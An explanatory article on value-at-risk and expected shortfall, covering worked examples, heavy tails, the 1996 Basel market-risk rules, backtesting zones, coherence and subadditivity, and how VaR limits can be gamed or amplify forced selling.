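# Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk metrics blind to the tail

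## What value-at-risk and expected shortfall measure

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) each summarize a portfolio's possible losses in a single figure. VaR is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. ES is the average loss on those rare days. Banks adopted VaR in the 1990s, and from 1996 international rules let them use it to calculate how much of their own money they needed to back their trading. VaR gave little warning of the losses of 2007 to 2009. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes those rules, then replaced VaR with ES in a framework it published in 2016. People still dispute whether ES measures rare, enormous losses any better. The same doubt applies to many measures of harm outside banking, including harm from AI systems, because they give an average or typical level.

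### Loss distributions and value-at-risk

A loss distribution gives the probability of each loss a portfolio might make over a stated period. A bank can't observe it directly, so it has to estimate it, usually from past price movements. We begin by assuming that the bank knows the distribution exactly, because VaR and ES differ even then.

Suppose two trading books each have a 98% chance of losing nothing over one day. Book A loses $10m with probability 2%. Book B loses $10m with probability 1.5% and $1,000m with probability 0.5%. The mean loss (each loss times its probability, added up) is $0.2m for Book A and $5.15m for Book B. The mean distinguishes the two books, but $5.15m is not an amount Book B can lose.

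VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution. To find a quantile, start at the smallest loss and add up probabilities until the total reaches a chosen level, which risk managers call the confidence level. VaR is the smallest loss whose cumulative probability reaches that level. With L for the loss and α for the confidence level:

VaR(α) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Book A has a 98% chance of no loss, which falls short of the 99% confidence level. Adding the 2% chance of a $10m loss brings the total to 100%, so the VaR is $10m. Book B also has a 98% chance of no loss, and adding the 1.5% chance of a $10m loss brings the total to 99.5%. This is past 99%, so the VaR is again $10m. It would be the same if Book B's $1,000m loss were $20m or a trillion dollars.

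The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss", which is easy to misread. The $10m is the worst loss in the best 99% of cases, and also the *smallest* loss in the worst 1%. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) thought it strange that risk managers should ask for that number more than any other. Books A and B illustrate their remark that it is easy to invent portfolios with the same VaR but very different dangers.

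VaR at a higher confidence level would have reflected this loss. At 99.6%, Book B's VaR rises to $1,000m while Book A's stays at $10m. But every level below 100% leaves some possible losses beyond it, and higher levels leave fewer past days from which to estimate VaR. At 97.5%, both books have a VaR of zero. When there are large gaps between possible losses, as here, a tiny change in the level can make VaR jump. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that ES varies continuously with the level.

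### Expected shortfall

ES at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The most direct way to compute it is to sort a long record of outcomes and average the worst 1%. If each loss occurs exactly as often as its probability implies, 10,000 days of Book B contain 50 days with a $1,000m loss, 150 with a $10m loss and 9,800 with no loss. The worst 100 days are all 50 of the $1,000m days and 50 of the $10m days, so Book B's ES is their average, $505m. Book A's worst 100 days are all $10m days, so its ES is $10m.

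The general formula averages VaR over every confidence level above the chosen one:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

For Book B, VaR is $10m at levels from 99% to 99.5% and $1,000m from 99.5% to 100%. The two ranges are equally wide, so the average is $505m, as before. At the 97.5% level, the worst 2.5% of cases include some days with no loss, which lowers the average.

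| | Book A | Book B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss | $0.2m | $5.15m |
| 97.5% VaR | $0 | $0 |
| 99% VaR | $10m | $10m |
| 97.5% ES | $8m | $206m |
| 99% ES | $10m | $505m |

Many texts, including *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) and the Basel glossary, define ES more simply as the average of the losses that exceed VaR. The two definitions agree when losses vary continuously, but they can differ widely when losses are discrete. In Book B, the only loss above the $10m VaR is $1,000m, so the simpler average is $1,000m. Including losses equal to VaR lowers the average to $257.5m, because it then covers the worst 2% of cases. Neither figure is the average of the worst 1%. Book A has no loss above its VaR, so the simpler definition gives no value for it.

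Acerbi and Tasche's definition deals with this by counting only as many of the $10m cases as it takes to fill the worst 1%. This matters in practice because loan portfolios have lumpy losses of this kind. Acerbi and Tasche used two risky bonds to show that a conditional average can violate subadditivity, the property that the measured risk of two portfolios combined never exceeds the sum of their separate measured risks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues had made subadditivity a condition of a sound risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). ES is also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

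ES is an average, so it also leaves out how losses vary within the tail. A third book that lost exactly $505m in each of its worst 1% of cases would have the same 99% ES as Book B, although its largest loss would be about half of Book B's.

In both formulas, L can represent losses other than money lost by a bank. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes both measures for workflows that use AI. In its example of a delivery business, a loss might be a cost or a delay.

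### Heavy tails

Real portfolios have far more than three possible outcomes, so it matters how quickly the probabilities shrink as losses grow in the tail, the far end of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, they shrink very quickly. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, used this distribution to calculate how often a daily loss should reach a given number of standard deviations, or sigmas, from the mean. A loss of three sigmas or more should occur about once in 741 trading days, a loss of five or more once in almost 14,000 years, and a loss of seven or more once in about 3.1 billion years.

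In a heavy tail, very large losses are far more likely than under a normal distribution, so a few events can make up most of the total loss. The usual textbook model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the smallest possible loss. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The table compares a normal distribution with mean zero and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, both scaled to a 99% VaR of $10m.

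| | Normal | Pareto, a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss above $10m | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| Loss above $20m | about 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Loss above $30m | about 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 900 |
| Loss above $100m | less than 1 in 10¹¹⁹ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% ES | $11.5m | $20m |

*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) collects the formulas behind the ES figures. For a Pareto distribution with exponent a, ES is VaR multiplied by a/(a − 1) at every confidence level. ES is therefore twice VaR when the exponent is 2 and three times VaR when it is 1.5. At an exponent of 1.1, ES is eleven times VaR, and the worst 1% of days account for about two-thirds of expected losses. At an exponent of 1 or below, VaR is still finite but ES is infinite, so the average loss on the bad days never settles, however long the record grows.

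If losses are normally distributed, 99% ES is only about 15% higher than 99% VaR, and VaR already implies nearly everything about the tail. Which of the two a bank reports therefore matters mainly when losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution.

A normal distribution can greatly understate the chance of large market losses. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fitted one to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of a one-day fall of more than 10% was 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷. In March 2020, the index had two such falls within four days of each other, measuring 10.52% and 13.84% in logarithmic returns.

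In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb treats this sort of mismatch as evidence against the model. A ten-sigma loss has a probability of 1 in 203 under one heavy-tailed distribution (a Student t with tail exponent 2), but around 10⁻²³ under a normal distribution. Such a loss is therefore strong evidence that the distribution is not normal, even to someone who had been almost sure that it was.

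### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

Banks need figures like these because they work mostly with borrowed money. A bank must repay its depositors and bondholders in full. Its capital is the part of its funding it does not have to repay, chiefly shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. When the bank's assets lose value, its capital shrinks by the same amount, and if losses use it up, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Capital is a source of funds, which the bank has already spent on loans and securities, so Farag, Harland and Nixon warned in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading.

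The primer also separates expected losses from unexpected ones. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default can cover that loss by charging a little over 5% interest. Capital is for losses beyond the expected level. By this reasoning, Book B's mean loss of $5.15m is a cost of doing business, and capital matters for the day it loses $1,000m. A bank that owned only Book B and held capital equal to its 99% VaR of $10m would lose 100 times its capital that day. With capital of $505m, its 99% ES, the bank would still fail, but its creditors would lose about half as much.

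The minimum amounts of capital come from the Basel Committee, the main global standard setter for bank regulation according to its *Charter*. In March 2026 it had 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2026). Its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing its standards into their own law and may set stricter ones, so a change to the standards applies to a bank only once that bank's own authorities adopt it. The Committee's rules on market risk, the risk of loss from movements in market prices, apply mainly to the trading book, the positions a bank holds for trading.

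### Three ways a risk number can miss a disaster

A bank can report a risk of $10m and then lose $1,000m for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The measure may ignore the size of tail losses, as VaR does in the two-book example. The bank knew every probability exactly, yet 99% VaR ranked the books as equals. The Basel Committee concedes in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) that VaR "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability of occurring", and that this gave banks a perverse incentive to hold positions with limited risk in normal conditions but a great deal in the tail. If capital requirements are based on VaR, Book B needs no more capital than Book A, so a bank can keep any extra profit it earns for bearing the $1,000m risk without holding more capital. Replacing VaR with ES removes this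 fault.

ES is much less helpful when the data come from calm times. Suppose that Book B's $1,000m losses occur only in crises and that the bank estimates its loss distribution from quiet years. The record contains some $10m losses and nothing larger, and the bank computes a 99% ES of $10m from it. The same result can occur by chance. Even if the $1,000m loss had an independent 0.5% chance of occurring each day, a 250-day record would omit it 29% of the time. The Basel Committee found a version of this problem in correlations. Banks had used pre-crisis data to estimate how far gains in one market would offset losses in another, and the diversification they expected disappeared in the crisis.

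A risk model can also leave out an exposure entirely. It covers a list of risk factors, such as interest rates and share prices, and a position can lose money through something that is not on the list. Neither better averaging nor a longer history of the listed factors fixes this. According to the Basel Committee, banks' own models before the crisis did not include every risk factor that could cause material losses. VaR also covered only a ten-day period, which was too short to account for losses from a bond issuer's default or downgrade. As the market in traded credit grew in the early 2000s, banks built up large positions exposed to such losses in their trading books, with too little capital behind them.

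## How value-at-risk became the banks' standard measure, 1994 to 1998

### One number for a trading floor

A large bank trades bonds, shares, currencies and options, and each desk describes its risk differently. A bond trader might quote the loss from a small rise in interest rates, while an options trader also tracks changes in volatility. Adding these figures together makes no sense, so senior managers can't use them to work out how much the whole bank might lose tomorrow, or whether one desk is taking more risk than another. VaR gives an amount of money and a probability for any portfolio, so managers can compare it across desks, set limits on it, and check the next day whether the loss exceeded the forecast.

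Several large banks began using VaR for their trading portfolios in the early 1990s. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), O'Brien and Szerszen attribute VaR's spread to its transparency and to banks' ability to calculate it for an entire portfolio and update it regularly.

J.P. Morgan made value-at-risk widely available in October 1994, when it published RiskMetrics, a fifty-page description of its own approach, along with free data on volatilities and correlations in roughly twenty markets. There was little standardization at the time, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, and the model became the benchmark. By mid-1998 the technical document had gone through three updates and grown to almost 300 pages.

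### The variance-covariance method

RiskMetrics popularized the variance-covariance method, which assumes that market movements follow a normal distribution and that each position gains or loses value in proportion to them. Under these assumptions, a bank can calculate value-at-risk from the size of its positions, the volatility of each market (the standard deviation of its daily movements) and the correlation between each pair of markets.

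Suppose a bank owns $300m of shares with a daily volatility of 1% and $800m of foreign currency with a daily volatility of 0.5%. One standard deviation is $3m for the shares and $4m for the currency. If s₁ and s₂ stand for these amounts and ρ for the correlation, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is:

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

With no correlation between the two positions, their combined standard deviation is $5m. A normally distributed loss has a 99% chance of staying below 2.33 standard deviations, so the 99% VaR is $11.6m. Measured separately, the positions have VaRs of $7.0m and $9.3m, which add up to $16.3m. The difference is the benefit of diversification, which depends on the correlation. If the correlation rose to 1, VaR would be $16.3m even though the bank had not changed its positions.

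Volatility changes over time, so RiskMetrics gave recent days more weight. It updated its estimate of the variance (the square of the volatility, σ) every day, using that day's return, r:

σ²(tomorrow) = 0.94 × σ²(today) + 0.06 × r²(today)

With a decay factor of 0.94, each day's return starts with a weight of 6%, which then shrinks by 6% a day. About half of the total weight falls on the latest 11 trading days and 99% on the latest 75. If estimated volatility is 1% and the market falls by 5%, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so volatility rises to 1.56% and VaR increases by 56% overnight.

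The method is quick, but it assumes the thin tail of a normal distribution. It also handles options badly, because an option's value doesn't move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. A large bank can be exposed to several thousand risk factors, and with 3,000 factors it has to estimate about 4.5 million correlations.

### Historical simulation

Historical simulation avoids estimating correlations. The bank takes a record of past market movements, often a few hundred days long, and calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost under each day's movements. It then ranks the results. With 250 days, the worst 1% is two and a half days, so the 99% VaR is the third-largest loss.

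The bank revalues its current positions because its past profits reflect whatever it owned at the time. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, uses a hypothetical fund that sells options on a share index to illustrate the problem. As long as nobody exercises the options, the fund earns a steady return, and a VaR calculated from its past returns is "totally misleading". Revaluing the options under past market movements could reveal the danger if the record includes large ones.

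Historical simulation captures correlations because each past day's data includes the movements of all markets together, and it does not require the bank to assume a normal distribution. O'Brien and Szerszen describe it as the most common method at banks. Three of the five large US banks they studied, with data mostly from the early 2000s onwards, used its standard form.

But the method can apply only market movements in the record. In a 250-day record, the sizes of the two largest losses don't affect VaR, as long as they remain the two largest.

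### How a calm record lowers VaR

Either method can give a low figure if the calibration period, the past data from which the model takes its estimates, was calm. Suppose a bank owns $100m of shares after a long period in which daily volatility was 0.7%, about the average for the S&P 500 from 2004 to 2006, according to Jorion. If returns are normally distributed, the 99% VaR is $1.6m. Volatility then triples to 2.1% and stays there, so the correct VaR is $4.9m from the first turbulent day. The table shows how quickly three estimates would typically approach $4.9m if the bank added each new day to its data immediately.

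| Turbulent trading days so far | RiskMetrics update, 0.94 | Historical simulation, one year of data | Historical simulation, three years of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.6m | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| 10 | $3.5m | $1.9m | $1.7m |
| 20 | $4.2m | $2.4m | $1.8m |
| 60 | $4.8m | $3.6m | $2.4m |
| 125 | $4.9m | $4.3m | $3.3m |
| 250 | $4.9m | $4.9m | $3.9m |

On the first turbulent day, the chance of a loss above $1.6m is about 22%, when it should be 1%. After a month, the RiskMetrics estimate has closed most of the gap, but historical simulation with three years of data has barely moved. The three-year column is the most realistic for the banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, which used one to five years of data, and about three on average. These banks also took about a month, on average, to add new market data. With that delay, the table's last two columns would stay at $1.6m for the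 first 20 days.

A longer record is more likely to include a past crisis, which would raise VaR before the next one, but it gives new data less weight. A shorter record responds faster but may contain only quiet days.

### The 1996 market risk amendment

The Basel Committee (then spelled Basle) had no capital requirement for market risk before 1996. In April 1993 it proposed a standardised approach, in which the regulator's formula sets the capital. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed to let them. The Basle Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), dated 4 January, offered both options. A bank that chose the internal models approach needed its supervisor's approval and had to follow these rules, which the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, published for the Committee:

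- The bank calculates VaR every day at a 99% confidence level.
- VaR covers a ten-day horizon. The bank may calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16.
- The calibration period is at least one year, and the bank updates its data at least every three months.
- The bank may use variance-covariance, historical simulation or another type of model, so long as it covers all material risks.

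The formula for capital was:

capital = the higher of yesterday's VaR and m × the average VaR of the last 60 business days

The multiplier m was at least three. For the $100m of shares in the calm period, a one-day VaR of $1.6m becomes a ten-day VaR of $5.1m and a capital requirement of $15.4m.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. If returns were normally distributed, three times the 99% VaR would be a loss of about seven standard deviations, too improbable to be worth holding capital against. The Basle Committee defended the multiplier because the models could be wrong. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) listed fat tails, abrupt changes in volatilities and correlations, and exceptional events that models could not adequately capture. The Committee also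 wanted banks to have enough capital for losses that built up over a long period of bad markets.

So regulators knew that VaR could miss the tail and made a rough allowance for it, but they used the same multiple for every portfolio. Tripling would give $30m for both Book A and Book B, the two trading books with a 99% VaR of $10m, although Book A could lose no more than $10m and Book B could lose $1,000m.

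The Committee also acknowledged the calibration problem, writing in the overview that a short observation period could produce "a very low measure of risk" after an unusually long calm, and that a long one would respond slowly. It had considered requiring two periods, but decided that the costs generally outweighed the benefits and compromised on a one-year minimum.

This compromise barred banks from using the fastest estimate in the table, RiskMetrics with a decay factor of 0.94, to calculate capital. Banks that weighted some days more heavily than others had to keep the weighted average age of their data at six months or more, and a decay factor of 0.94 gives an average age of about 17 trading days. A supervisor could, however, tell a bank to use a shorter period after a surge in volatility. The 60-day average slowed the response further. In the example above, 20 turbulent days raise VaR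 from historical simulation with one year of data by about half, but raise the 60-day average by only about 7%.

The final rules were looser than the 1995 proposal in one respect. The proposal would have made banks add up their VaRs for shares, currencies, interest rates and commodities, but the amendment let them use correlations between these categories if the supervisor thought their method sound. For the bank with shares and foreign currency, the change could lower VaR from $16.3m to as little as $11.6m. Yet the amendment noted that some correlations had approached 1 or −1 for several days during the 1987 crash and the bond market fall of early 1994.

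Banks had to run stress tests, which estimate losses in specified extreme scenarios such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Managers were supposed to use the results when setting policies and trading limits, but the capital formula did not include them.

Even with the same confidence level and horizon, two banks could report different VaRs for identical positions. When the Committee asked a few banks to measure the same test portfolio of about 200 positions, the results were "quite disparate", according to Charles Freeland of the BIS (panel discussion in Hellwig and Staub, 1996, *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models*), partly because the banks had chosen calibration periods ranging from six months to five years. The results were much closer together in later tests, which used a better portfolio and the Committee's own parameters.

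The rules were to take effect by the end of 1997. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies adopted them in a joint rule published in September 1996 (OCC, 1996).

### The backtest and its three zones

The Committee let banks measure their own risk, so it needed a way to catch models that understated it. It chose a backtest, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the last twelve months (about 250 trading days) on which its loss was larger than the VaR forecast. Banks call such a day an exceedance or an exception. An accurate 99% VaR has a 1% chance of an exceedance each day, so the expected number is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 a year.

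The actual number varies by chance. If days are independent, it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) used this distribution to define three zones.

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% |
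| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4, 3.5, 3.65, 3.75 or 3.85 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose with each exceedance unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden and lasting change in the markets.

With so few exceedances, the test can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of landing in the green zone, and one that covers 98% has a 43.9% chance. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but would also penalize accurate models more often. The errors the test misses can be significant, since for normally distributed losses the correct 99% VaR is nearly 25% larger than the figure that covers 97% of days.

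A larger sample would reduce this problem, but the count would still ignore the size of losses. Suppose a bank holds Book B for a year and correctly reports a VaR of $10m. It should expect 1.25 exceedances, each a $1,000m loss. The chance of four or fewer is about 99%, so the bank would almost certainly stay in the green zone and keep its multiplier of three. The Basle Committee called the size of an exceedance "another relevant piece of information" and told supervisors to worry more about large ones, but it left them to judge how much weight to give size.

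Four exceedances in one week also count the same as four spread over a year, although a cluster suggests that the model is adjusting too slowly to the market. The backtest uses one-day VaR, so it doesn't directly check the ten-day figure that sets the capital. The Committee chose the one-day measure because a trading portfolio can change so much in ten days that comparing its results with the original forecast would mean little.

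Fees can also make a weak model look better than it is. VaR covers only changes in the value of a bank's positions, but the bank's daily trading result may include fees and commissions, which offset some of its losses. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second backtest on the results they would have had if they had left each day's closing positions unchanged.

Martin Hellwig, an economist who chaired the 1996 panel, objected that the backtest discarded information about the size of losses. He also doubted that it made sense to divide models into accurate and inaccurate ones, because markets keep changing and a year of good results might mean little for the next. Until then, banks had built risk models for their own use. Now that the models also determined required capital, Hellwig warned, a bank might design its model partly to keep that requirement low, or keep one model for itself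 and another for the regulator. Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation replied that a second set of models would break the rules, which required banks to use the same model for capital and for daily risk management. Hellwig still saw no reasonable alternative to quantitative models, but wanted the people who built them to be more independent of the bank's management.

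## Warnings before the crisis, 1997 to 2006

### Taleb against Jorion

In 1997, as banks prepared to use their own models to calculate capital, Nassim Taleb and Philippe Jorion argued in print about whether VaR did more harm than good. Taleb was an options trader, and Jorion was a finance professor who had written a book on VaR. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) wrote that they agreed on many core points but drew different conclusions. Jorion wanted banks to supplement VaR with other methods, whereas Taleb wanted them to suspend it.

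Taleb's main complaint was that nobody knew how to estimate the probabilities of rare events, especially for portfolios of many securities. In portfolios of 75 securities, which is small for a trading room, he had often seen moves of seven standard deviations or more during quiet markets. Such moves are practically impossible under a normal distribution, so Taleb concluded that the model was wrong. He didn't think banks could fix it by fattening the tails after each crisis, because people adjust and the next crisis is different. Bond prices rose sharply in the crash of 1987, for example, but when Taleb bet on another rise in the smaller crash of 1989, the bet went wrong.

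Taleb also thought a wrong number was worse than none. It would encourage untrained people to take risks with other people's money, and after a disaster it would let bankers excuse themselves by blaming an event that was improbable according to their model. Some risk managers defended VaR by saying that it worked on average. Taleb replied that the aim of risk management is survival, and quoted a traders' rule: "Never cross a river because it is on average 4 feet deep." He wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without assigning probabilities.

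Jorion returned to the subject five years later in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, writing that losses larger than VaR simply reflected its well-known limitations. A bank should expect its losses to exceed VaR with some regularity, so he found it "somewhat astonishing" that the figure might have lulled anyone into a false sense of security. This is a fair answer to people who complain that losses exceeded VaR at all, but not to Taleb's complaint that some losses were far too large for the model to be right. Taleb's alternative also has a gap, because a regulator can't use a list of scenarios to set capital requirements unless someone decides which scenarios count.

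### The coherence axioms

Even if a bank could estimate the loss distribution perfectly, VaR might still be a poor way to summarize it. Artzner and colleagues approached this question by setting out four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". If ρ(L) is the measured risk of a portfolio with loss L, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every possible case, its measured risk is at least as high.
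- Homogeneity: doubling every position doubles the measured risk. More generally, ρ(aL) = aρ(L) for any positive a.
- Translation invariance: adding an amount k of safe cash lowers the measured risk by k, so ρ(L − k) = ρ(L) − k.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

VaR has the first three properties but can violate subadditivity. Suppose a bank can buy two bonds, each with an independent 0.8% chance of defaulting and losing $100m.

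| | One bond | Both bonds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no loss | 99.2% | 98.41% |
| Chance of losing $100m | 0.8% | 1.59% |
| Chance of losing $200m | none | 0.0064% |
| 99% VaR | $0 | $100m |
| 99% ES | $80m | $101m |

Each bond has a 99.2% chance of no loss, which is above the 99% confidence level, so its VaR is zero. With both bonds, the chance of no loss drops to 0.992², or 98.41%, and VaR rises to $100m. ES gives a more sensible result. For one bond, the worst 1% of cases consists of 0.8% with a $100m loss and 0.2% with no loss, so the average is $80m. For both bonds, nearly all of the worst 1% consists of $100m losses, and the rare double default raises the average slightly, to $100.6m, well below the $160m sum of the separate figures.

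If each bond belongs to a different trading desk, both desks report a VaR of zero, and a manager who adds the figures gets zero for a bank with a 1.6% chance of losing at least $100m. VaR also discourages diversification. If the bank sells the second bond and doubles its holding of the first, it has a 0.8% chance of losing $200m. Its VaR falls to zero, even though its ES rises from $101m to $160m.

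### Does VaR violate subadditivity in practice?

The bonds are a convenient example, and VaR may behave better for the assets banks usually trade. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail if the assets' tails follow a power law, as in a Pareto distribution, with an exponent (the tail index) greater than 1. The assets' extreme returns may be correlated, but they also must not be exactly proportional to each other.

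Their simplest case has two independent assets, each with Pareto losses of exponent a. A very large combined loss almost always comes from one asset, and either asset can cause it, so the chance of exceeding a high threshold is about twice that for a single asset. To bring this probability back down to the chosen level, the threshold has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/a):

VaR of both ≈ 2^(1/a) × VaR of one

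The separate VaRs of the two assets add up to twice the VaR of one. With a tail index of 3, the combined VaR is only 1.26 times that of one asset, so diversification lowers it. At a tail index of 1 there is no benefit, and at 0.5 the combined VaR is four times that of one asset. According to Daníelsson and colleagues, most financial assets have a tail index between 3 and 5, well above the level at which the benefit disappears.

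The proof covers only the far tail, so they also ran simulations at the 99% and 95% confidence levels. They used Student t distributions with one to six degrees of freedom (the number equals the tail index) and a volatility model fitted to Microsoft and Goldman Sachs shares. VaR often violated subadditivity with one degree of freedom, but rarely or never in the other cases. They concluded that subadditivity alone was no reason to choose a more complicated measure.

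The exceptions are assets whose prices usually barely move but occasionally jump, such as a pegged currency that might be devalued, a high-risk short-term bond or certain options. In one example, two independent assets have normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 0.9% chance of losing a further 10. Each has a 99% VaR of 3.1, but their combined VaR is 9.8, well above the 6.2 from adding their separate VaRs. Daníelsson and colleagues thought such assets were rare and easy to identify, and that risk models should treat them separately.

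Their argument is convincing for shares and floating currencies but much weaker for credit, because their exceptions include bonds that pay steadily until they default. When they wrote, banks were adding credit positions to their trading books. Even when VaR is subadditive, it does not measure the size of losses beyond it.

Other critics objected to the subadditivity axiom itself. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, showed that such a measure can lower a merged company's required capital so much that the risk of losses exceeding that capital increases. Size can also add risk, because a bank that owns most of a market can't sell quickly without pushing the price down.

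### Selling insurance against rare events

A bank or trader can choose a portfolio because its VaR is low. Seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, raised this problem in response to the Basel Committee's proposals for its next set of rules, Basel II. Their paper, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), pointed out that a bank could legally use options to move risk out of the part of the distribution that sets its capital and into the tail.

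Book A, for example, loses $10m on 2% of days. Its trader buys insurance that covers the loss on 1.2% of days and pays for it by selling insurance that costs the bank another $15m on the remaining 0.8%. If each contract is priced at its expected payout, both are priced at $0.12m a day, so the trade has no net cost.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a loss | 2% | 0.8% |
| Size of the loss | $10m | $25m |
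| Mean loss | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| 99% VaR | $10m | $0 |
| 99% ES | $10m | $20m |

The trader has reduced VaR to zero but made the worst loss two and a half times as large. If the trader sells insurance against an even rarer event, nobody may notice for years. When a payout has a 0.1% chance each day, the trader has a 78% chance of going 250 trading days, or a year, without one. The premiums look like steady profit, which is why another of Taleb's trading rules was to beware of traders with a steady income.

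This kind of trade need not involve any deliberate attempt to cheat. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, published in 2001, worked out what an ordinary investor would do under a VaR limit. Their investor trades continuously and wants to maximize the expected utility, u, of final wealth, W. The limit sets a floor F, such as 90% of initial wealth, and final wealth may fall below it with a probability of no more than α. The problem is:

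maximize E[u(W)] subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

W₀ is initial wealth. The factor ξ is the price today of one dollar in a given future state of the world, divided by the probability of that state. This factor is high in a crash, when everyone is poorer and an extra dollar is worth more. Insurance that pays out in a crash therefore costs more than insurance that pays out equally often in a mild downturn.

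The solution divides future states into three ranges. In good states, the investor's wealth stays above the floor without insurance. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys none. The limit restricts how often wealth falls below the floor but not how far it falls, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave the most expensive states uninsured. The investor pays for insurance against moderate losses from the same budget, which leaves less wealth in the worst states than if there were no limit.

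This second effect is small. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, the VaR limit made losses in the worst states 1% to 10% larger than having no limit. They found a much wider gap between the VaR limit and a cap on expected losses, a relative of ES that limits the average shortfall below the floor, weighted by state prices. In one typical case, losses in the worst states were nearly twice as large under the VaR limit as under the cap. The ratio depends heavily on how strict the cap is. In the same case, it was 3.4 with a cap of 0.5% of initial wealth and 1.3 with a cap of 2%.

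The result also depends on Basak and Shapiro's assumption that prices move continuously. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps, which push the investor toward insuring every state and so reduce the problem. The loophole in the Book A example exists with or without jumps, because the 99% cut-off alone makes the trade attractive.

### Shared limits and forced selling

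The 2001 response to Basel II also argued that a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts if enough banks act on it. The argument would apply to any risk measure that rises with volatility.

Suppose a bank is at its VaR limit when the measured volatility of its assets rises by half. VaR also rises by half, so the bank has to sell a third of its position to get back under the limit. If one bank does this, someone else buys the assets and little happens. If many banks own the same assets and use similar models, they sell together, the price drops, and measured volatility rises again, which forces another round of sales. No bank takes account of the damage its sales do to the others. Daníelsson and colleagues called such risk endogenous, meaning it comes from the behavior of the people in the market.

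In simulations by Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand, VaR rules made price falls worse by restricting buyers. Without a limit, investors who are comfortable with risk buy when others have to sell. A VaR limit stops some of them from buying, so prices fall further, and the market can even collapse when it otherwise wouldn't. The feedback also undermines the risk estimates. In calm periods investors do different things, and their trades roughly cancel out. Once they all start selling, the market behaves differently, and data from just before the crisis become useless for estimating risk.

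The response gave two historical examples. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and they all tried to sell at once. In the crash of 1987, funds that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, all tried to make the same trades. Both cases suggest that many investors following the same strategy can deepen a fall, but neither strategy was a VaR limit.

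Jorion accepted that the argument would be serious if true, and tested whether it could explain the turbulence of 1998. If banks had owned the same assets, they should have made and lost money on the same days, but the daily trading revenues of six large US banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. Banks also had far more capital than the rules required, so a higher requirement would not have forced them to sell, and hedge funds and investment banks had no such requirement. The requirement also moved too slowly to cause panic selling, because it used at least a year of data and averaged VaR over 60 days.

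Jorion cited Richard Roll's finding that in the 1987 crash, the five national markets with portfolio insurance fell less on average than the 18 without it.

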